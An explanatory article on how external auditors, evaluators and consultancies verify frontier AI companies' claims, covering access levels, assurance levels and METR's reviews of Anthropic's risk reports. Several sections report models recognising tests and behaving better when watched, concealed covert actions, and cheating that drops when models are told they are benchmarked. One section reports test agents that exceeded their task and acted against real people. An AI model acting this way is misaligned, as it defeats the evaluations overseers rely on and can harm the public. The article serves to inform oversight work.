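# How external auditors and consultancies can verify AI development and deployment

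## Who checks AI companies from outside, and what counts as checking?

External verification of AI means that someone outside an AI company gathers evidence about a claim the company has made and states whether the claim is true. These claims cover how the company trained a model, what it has changed since, which safeguards it runs and who uses the model. Customers, insurers, investors and governments rely on these claims but can rarely test them, because most of the evidence is in private records, code and data centres. Other industries faced the same problem long ago. Accountants examine company books, laboratories test electrical goods, and outsiders rely on their findings without seeing the confidential material behind them.

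AI companies have adopted the terms of these trades faster than the practices. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But no standard defines a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* An outside firm could deliver a test score, a certificate or a private memo, and people might call any of them an audit.

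### From training run to running service

A model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. The developer, the company that trains the model, feeds in text, code and images. At each step, the software has the model predict a missing piece, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights, and developers usually save snapshots (checkpoints) along the way.

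The raw model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks whose results a computer can check. This changes the weights again. Other companies can do the same to a model they rent or download.

Then engineers build a product around the model. They add standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that screen inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and routing rules that decide which of several models answers a request. Any of these can change what the user gets without changing the weights. Finally, the company copies the weights onto chips in data centres, possibly in several countries, and gives users access through an app or a programming interface. A deployer is any organisation that puts the system to use, whether or not it built the model. The first deployer is often the developer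 itself, whose staff may use a model before it is released, or use one that is never released.

How a company built a model, how it has changed it and how it deploys it are three different things to verify, and the evidence for each is in a different place. The evidence of how the model was built is in past training logs, checkpoints and records of chip use. To verify changes, the checker needs a fixed earlier version for comparison and a record of every edit since, including edits to prompts and filters. To verify deployment, the checker has to establish which version is running now, with what settings and for whom.

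Testing a copy of the model in an evaluator's own laboratory does not settle any of these by itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for treating one component as if it represented the whole system and the organisation around it. They focus on frontier AI, the general-purpose systems at or near the best performance available. They argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model has itself been audited.

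### What each word commits the checker to

This field uses two professional vocabularies. Testing laboratories and certifiers use the terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, two organisations that jointly write international technical standards. Accountants use the terms in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the rules of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for examining anything other than past financial accounts, which would include claims about AI. The table combines both vocabularies with the definitions of Brundage and colleagues and applies each term to an invented developer, Company A.

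| Term | Meaning | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring a property of a model, a system or an organisation | "Model 4 completed 31 of our 100 hacking tasks." |
| Verification | Confirming whether a specific claim is true | "Company A did run its hacking tests on Model 4 two weeks before release." |
| Audit | Examining evidence systematically against requirements fixed beforehand, and stating a conclusion | "Company A met eleven of the twelve requirements in its testing policy." |
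| Attestation | Issuing a statement that an object meets the requirements | "Company A's release procedure meets Standard X." |
| Declaration | Attestation by the company itself | "We, Company A, meet Standard X." |
| Certification | Attestation by an independent body | "Body B certifies that Company A meets Standard X." |
| Accreditation | Attestation about the checker | "Body B is competent and impartial enough to certify against Standard X." |
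| Limited assurance | A weaker level of confidence in an auditor's conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Company A skipped its tests." |
| Reasonable assurance | A stronger level of confidence | "In our opinion, Company A ran its tests, in all material respects." |

ISO/IEC uses "verification" only for checking claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. A claim about intended use, such as "this model will be safe in a hospital", can only be validated, meaning judged plausible. Company statements about safety can easily mix the two kinds of claim, so an auditor has to separate them before starting.

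"Attestation" is more confusing because certifiers and accountants use it differently. Certifiers use it to mean issuing the statement. For accountants, an attestation engagement is a job in which someone else, usually the company, did the measuring and the accountant checks the result. If the accountant does the measuring, the job is a direct engagement. This distinction matters a lot for AI, because a firm that only reviews Company A's test scores depends on Company A having run sensible tests.

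For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor can rely more on staff interviews and broad trends, examine fewer items, and test few or no internal controls. The auditor then reports only whether they found a problem, which is why the example uses a double negative. IAASB sets no percentage for either level, and limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance. Readers have to check a report's summary of procedures to see where in that range it falls.

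Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, because auditors sample, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues describe as an "expectations gap": the public believes an audit rules out fraud, while the auditors' actual mandate is more modest. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, AI Assurance Levels, partly to avoid the same misunderstanding.

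An auditor can also approve a claim except for a named problem (a qualified conclusion), reject it (an adverse conclusion), or report having too little evidence to conclude anything (a disclaimer). Under the accountants' rules, an auditor who cannot get the evidence needed for reasonable assurance may not use that as a reason to switch to limited assurance.

An audit needs criteria specific enough that two competent auditors would apply them in much the same way. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations, and criteria that are inadequate for reasonable assurance are also inadequate for limited assurance. Criteria are probably the weakest part of AI auditing at present, because there is no agreed standard for a safe model. An auditor can use the developer's own policy instead, but the audit then measures the company against a standard it set for itself.

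### The outside parties and their duties

Technical evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, test models and review developers' safety evidence. Developers usually decide whether to engage them, and *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, shows that they also choose when and how deeply. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, evaluators typically worked under one-off confidential contracts and depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator therefore owes its enforceable duties mostly to the developer, even if it has a public mission, and it cannot compel the developer to do anything. It can still test the public product with an ordinary customer's access, which was all that most evaluators had.

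A company's management or board, the people who will read the report, or a legislature may appoint an accounting firm. The firm writes for readers other than the company, and without such readers the job is not normally an assurance engagement. A professional code requires the firm to uphold integrity, objectivity, competence, confidentiality and proper conduct. Whether it also owes those readers a legally enforceable duty depends on the country and the case. IAASB suggests that the firm seek the company's agreement to provide all relevant records and let the firm question staff without restriction. If the company then withholds access, the firm can decline to give a conclusion, or resign. It cannot seize the records unless a statute has given it that power, which happens mainly in the public sector.

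Certification bodies follow a scheme that sets both the requirements and the method for assessing them. The company applies to the body and signs a contract with it. An accreditor vouches for the body's competence and impartiality, and the accreditor's own authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance of this kind, as its chief executive discloses in an article about the market in which it competes (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A certifier has no power to demand documents, but it can suspend or withdraw a certificate, which gives it some leverage over the company after the first visit. The certificate by itself carries no contractual or legal guarantee.

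Consultancies are hard to classify as outside checkers. In a consulting job, the client agrees the scope and the work is generally for the client's use alone, so the consultant's duty is to the client. ISO/IEC counts a consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control as a first party, as if the company were checking itself. But a firm's being known as a consultancy or an accounting firm doesn't settle which role it plays, because the two sell overlapping services. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), EY's guidance to boards on the agreement, has a risk-consulting partner as a co-author, though the firm is best known for audits.

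Accenture's work for Anthropic shows why the terms of a job matter more than its label. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. A week later, Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, reported that Anthropic had chosen the consultancy as a first step in this plan. Accenture's people are a first party in ISO/IEC's sense if they work under Anthropic's control, but they are doing assurance if they reach their own conclusion against stated criteria for readers outside Anthropic.

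The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test AI models before release. They answer to their governments, but developers take part voluntarily. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that President Trump signed an order on AI oversight in June 2026. Goryachev (2026) writes on a personal blog, in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that the framework that followed lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release but does not require them to.

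A regulator gets its task from a statute, so it can examine a company without being invited. It owes its duty to the public and can demand documents and answers within the statute's limits. It can also require a company to commission an assurance report, which gives the private auditor's requests some legal force.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing and governments to set the rules and punish negligence. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that one institution should not hold all the power over AI oversight. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are not neutral about who should do the auditing. They concede that a purely private system would be inadequate. A hybrid may yet emerge from the industry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have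 discussed a standards body to test models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from a proposal modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

### One claim, seen by each checker

In 2023 seven AI companies promised the US government that their systems would go through internal and external security testing before release. The promise appears in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Suppose Company A shortens this promise to "every model is safety-tested before release".

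Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because its terms are unclear. "Every" may or may not include a model that Company A has only trained a little further. "Model" could mean the weights alone or the weights with the filters on. "Release" may or may not include a preview for ten customers, or use by Company A's own engineers. A model could also be "tested" and fail.

A technical evaluator would check the claim "safety-tested". The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of confirming a developer's work. In replication, the evaluator reruns important tests with the same prompts and scoring, often choosing results that were surprising or close to a danger threshold. This requires a nearly identical version of the model and full notes on the original procedure, which are both hard to get. Even with both, the model's answers vary from run to run. In a methodology review, the evaluator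 asks whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, a biology quiz may measure knowledge of textbook microbiology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Such a review will not catch a bug in how Company A ran the quiz. In a holistic review, the evaluator examines the reasoning that leads from the test results to the decision to release the model. The evaluator might also skip Company A's tests and attack the safeguards with its own methods.

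An accounting firm would more naturally begin by checking whether every release was tested before launch. It would ask for a list of the year's releases, pick a sample, and trace each one to a dated test record and a sign-off from before the launch. It would also compare the list with another record, perhaps the logs of which models served customers, to see whether anything was missing. It would need a specialist to judge whether the tests were any good, but it would keep sole responsibility for the conclusion.

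The certifier checks whether Company A has a procedure that requires testing, whether staff follow it and whether someone corrects lapses. A company could pass with weak tests if the standard doesn't cover test quality. A consultancy on an ordinary advisory contract might design the same procedure, or find gaps in it, and report only to management.

Government testers would examine only the models Company A submitted, not "every" model, though they may have knowledge that private evaluators lack, for instance about classified weapons research. Confirming that the company has left nothing material off its list of models is what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. A private auditor can look for gaps in the records it receives, but most of them come from Company A. A regulator can order Company A to produce the list and penalise a false answer, if its statute allows.

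## What can an auditor learn at each level of access?

An auditor who checks Company A's claim that it safety-tests every model before release has to find out how the models behave and what the company's staff did with them. Access to a model helps the auditor learn how it behaves, but finding out what staff did requires access to records and people. Companies grant these two kinds of access separately and often grant little of either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little technical information, and days rather than weeks to work. It sorts access to the model itself into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box.

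### Access to the model

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. This can uncover dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, but when the model fails at a task, it is hard to tell why. If it doesn't produce working attack code, for example, it may lack the skill, its safety training may make it refuse, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the evaluator may have written a poor prompt.

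The developer can narrow this down without exposing the model's internals. It can switch off the filters, supply a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse, or show the evaluator the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. An evaluator with only the public product gets none of this. Limits on the number of requests may also leave the evaluator with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result.

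Even with these extras, sampling covers a tiny part of what a model might do. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer, but a service that receives the prompt a million times would give it about 100 times.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model calculates for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A language model writes one token at a time, so an evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a dangerous answer to get the chance of that exact wording, even if it never appears in a sample. This doesn't give the total risk, because other wordings could be just as harmful, but it can reveal rare behaviour that counting dangerous answers in a sample would miss.

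Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples, as grey-box access. Safety training can suppress an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning may bring the ability back. Testing a model after fine-tuning therefore gives a better estimate of the worst case, particularly for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's internal states as it runs. The evaluator can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any input or internal value would change the output, and use them to search for attacks rather than relying on trial and error. It can also train a probe, a small program that looks for internal patterns that accompany, say, false statements. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which white-box attacks found harmful behaviour that input-output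 tests had missed. The evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the weights, because the developer can run the model on its own servers and send back the results.

Researchers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought under black-box access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three levels but put it under grey-box access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do.

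Full access to the weights would still not settle Company A's claim. A file of weights doesn't record when anyone tested the model, what they did about the results, or how many other models the company has.

### Documents, logs and interviews

Documents show what the company meant to do and how it justified its decisions. Useful ones include release checklists, incident reports and the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. How much the auditor learns depends on how much the company discloses. A company may give only a yes-or-no statement about its own test results, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. It may also disclose its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. The auditor can judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test if the company shares the full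 reports and transcripts.

Logs record what happened, so a dated test log can contradict a checklist that lists the test as done before release. Machines write logs during the work, so logs are probably harder to alter afterwards than a memo, but the company still runs the machines and may choose which samples auditors see. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors rerun some of the company's tests themselves, and that they take a statistical signature of the model to confirm that customers are getting the version under audit.

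Interviews show how staff make decisions in practice, such as who can overrule a safety objection or what pressure the author of a document was under. Brundage and colleagues use this kind of information partly to decide how far to trust everything else. An interview is weak evidence by itself, since staff may not know the answer or may not give it. But if three engineers describe a procedure that differs from the written policy, the auditor has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

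In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or rerun ones that broke. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in which developers commit to ways of meeting the EU AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A longer window may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that it releases something different from what the evaluators tested.

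### Right about the model, wrong about the company

An auditor can do all this well and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for several ways this can happen.

The auditor may have examined only the developer's safest model. A developer usually has many, including research models that only staff use, previews for partners, versions for a single customer, and models whose weights are held in a customer's own data centre. Suppose an auditor finds that Company A's public chatbot has sound safeguards, but the company's engineers are using a stronger model with fewer filters and permission to edit the company's code. The auditor would be right about the chatbot but would have learned almost nothing about the riskier model.

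Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out when other software gives it tools and splits the job into small steps. Testing the bare model can also overstate the danger, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

A secure product doesn't guarantee secure weights. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, yet guard its training systems poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Even an accurate finding can become outdated through configuration drift, when the company changes a filter or a tool after the audit.

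Their remedy is to audit the whole company: its models, systems, chips and governance. A gap in the compute accounting, for instance, could point to an undisclosed training run. They are probably right that only an audit this broad can support a conclusion about the company, but it requires much more access and, as they accept, is hard to achieve. A narrower audit is still worth having if its conclusion names the system and version audited and is limited to them.

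### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly to show which of these errors an audit has ruled out. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word. The costs below are estimates with what they call "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
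|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need skilled testing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable already |
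| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of chip use; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
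| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed compute accounting; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion or compromised monitoring; tampering in the chip supply chain | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
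| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; access to weights and training data; short-notice site inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

In practice, the levels differ in what the auditor can attest to. At AAL-1, the auditor might state that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could state that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules for one product. Verifying Company A's claim about "every model" requires at least AAL-3, because an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't hiding a model. Even AAL-3 may not be enough if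 "every model" includes small fine-tuned versions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They intend AAL-4 for extreme cases, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an AI safety agreement.

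The forecast for AAL-2 now looks too optimistic, though it is hard to score because it was about what auditors would be able to do, and an audit can be feasible even if no company agrees to it. The forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in procedures to protect companies' secrets, and both were still unsettled in May 2026. Hurel and colleagues found no widely accepted framework for matching types of evaluation to the access they require. In the same month, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) was still arguing for much of the technical access that AAL-2 assumes. Four months later, Krywko found that no standard defined a rigorous AI audit. A single review, perhaps one of METR's, could have reached AAL-2 even if the methods were not ready for general use.

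The date Brundage and colleagues gave for AAL-3, early 2027, has not arrived, and they made it conditional on significant investment starting soon. Meeting it seems unlikely because AAL-3 requires everything in AAL-2 and much more.

### When a model recognises the test

Any behavioural test relies on the assumption that the model acts much the same when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption because the model may behave more safely during the test than in ordinary use.

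Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. When AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites these figures from Anthropic's documentation. An auditor who looked only for open remarks about testing would probably have missed most of the cases in which the model recognised a test.

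Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 as it worked, to measure how reasoning about being in a test affected its behaviour. When the researchers removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that the model concealed, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, but o3 is now an old model.

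A newer, much rougher experiment points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model that it is being tested is different from the model suspecting it on its own.

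Evaluation awareness weakens evidence of good behaviour much more than evidence of misbehaviour. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only in tests can produce identical outputs, and an auditor can't tell them apart by running more tests that the model recognises. If a model misbehaves in a test it has probably recognised, the auditor still has a warning, although the model may have treated the scenario as unreal.

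Readings from inside the model can help auditors detect evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which found unexpressed awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for expressed awareness. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported internal readings that connected the awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, outsiders can't correct the test results for it.

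The chain of thought is a common substitute for internal readings, but oversight that relies on it may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a blog post based on pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

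### How much access is enough?

The EU Code provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (ALs) to define it. ALs rate only the access, while AALs rate the whole audit, so AL2 and AAL-2 are different.

AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for releases that are significantly more capable. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit a step change in ability or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their reading of the Code, and they expect that the standards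 may change.

Apollo Research argues that white-box access should already count as the state of the art for testing whether humans could lose control of a model. It wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is always present and affects every black-box result. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer.

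Apollo Research also asks for steering, in which researchers find the internal pattern associated with being in a test, suppress it while the model runs, and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer shows that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

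This parity rule is hard to argue against, because a developer that has used a method internally has already shown it to be feasible and worth using. The evidence for the broader claim is weaker. Much of it comes from developers' own research, and the internal readings also need interpretation. For example, another of Anthropic's methods found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Apollo Research, which wrote the piece with Brundage's institute, AVERI, also has a stake in wider access because it carries out these evaluations.

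The disagreement with Charnock and colleagues is smaller than it looks from the labels. On their scale, everything on Apollo Research's minimum list can count as black-box or grey-box access. Only steering clearly requires white-box access, because it changes the model's internal states.

### The developers' worry about leaks

Deeper access gives an outsider more to steal, misuse or lose. A skilled attacker can work out parts of a model's design from token probabilities. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

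The closest precedent for a leak by an evaluator is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. But even white-box testing doesn't require a developer to distribute the model. Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues list did not involve evaluators, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely, though they accept that preventing one takes staff time that developers may not have.

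Hurel and colleagues try to match each kind of access to its risks, and then to controls. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, had support from Google, and describe their risk ratings as indicative. The table summarizes part of their scheme.

| What the evaluator can do | Main risks | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Training an imitation on its answers; finding ways round the safeguards | Access only to what the test needs; review of query patterns; rules for disclosing flaws |
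| Read the model's internals | Theft of the weights | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports; session logs |
| Change the model's internals | Tampering; removal of safeguards | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment |
| See training data and methods | Rebuilding the model's abilities elsewhere | Need-to-know approval; separate compartments |
| Any of these | Stolen logins; accounts that stay open after the job | Hardware security keys; automatic expiry |

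They rate permission to change the model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Queries and evaluation results carry the least risk overall, but still carry some. This weakens the case for refusing all deeper access, because a developer can let an evaluator read activations, for example, without letting it alter the model that customers use.

Companies in other industries already show secrets to outsiders under controlled conditions. Before a merger, a buyer's team may study confidential files in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space, and those who see the files stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors, who could also work on the developer's premises or on devices the developer issues and monitors. The developer could divide the work so that no single auditor sees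 everything.

A developer that can monitor the auditor's tests could train its next model to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can neither observe nor influence.

Secure enclaves are meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the tests, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but so far only with small systems not in production.

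Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models. Enclaves also suit tests that both sides can fix in advance, but investigators often decide what to examine next based on what they have just found. For now, on-site work and controlled remote access are probably more practical for a frontier audit.

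An evaluator has to contain the model as well as protect the developer's secrets. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a small private evaluator might struggle to do the same.

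## What have outside evaluators been shown inside frontier AI companies?

Most published accounts of outsiders reading a frontier company's internal evidence come from METR, a non-profit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations of specific models since March 2023, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models. Since August 2025, METR has also read internal documents, questioned staff and studied records of what AI systems did inside companies.

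### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report in which it argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting a flaw in code or corrupting its successors' training data. METR's task was to check Anthropic's argument, which is less work than building an independent one.

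According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its behaviour tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 fell below an autonomy threshold. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. The public version of the risk report had small cuts to text about how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic stated that METR had access to all the redacted text. METR judged the cuts reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one.

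METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its assessment depended. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability, and that METR had seen the model's raw reasoning rather than a summary. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To test them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence that the whole checklist was accurate.

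Anthropic had initially indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave out the real reasons for its actions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR depended on Anthropic's staff to find the error, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much effective computation had grown from one model to the next.

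METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might act on simple bad motives without writing any reasoning about them. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic made revisions, the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

The next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, began in February 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic showed METR the five passages it was cutting from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers eased METR's concerns. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR privately that people had done a basic check of the 4% of environments where the scan had failed. Other answers added doubt.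 Anthropic admitted to methodological problems in one sabotage test that had probably made the model look more capable than it was, and METR became slightly more likely to expect uncaught errors in other experiments.

METR could have made one of its most telling criticisms without inside access. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic cited a survey in which none of 16 employees believed it could be made to do so within three months. But the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, showed that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but could not tell how much.

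Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the one that covers Anthropic's original text. This is good practice, because the later review only shows how sound Anthropic's reasoning was after METR had helped to fix it. METR again agreed with the company's conclusion, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

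In May 2026 METR was more critical of another of Anthropic's arguments, finding the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, in its section on automated research, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. The section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously before fully automating it.

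METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field, suggested that the model couldn't do it. In effect, METR replaced Anthropic's argument, which had failed to prove the conclusion, with its own. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

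### One question for four companies

METR had more freedom to choose its question in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that developed them. METR uses this term for a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

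Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI, how capable the models were and how fast they were improving. METR assessed the companies as they stood between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not they were about to release anything. Examining only the public products could have missed risks from the models and practices inside the companies.

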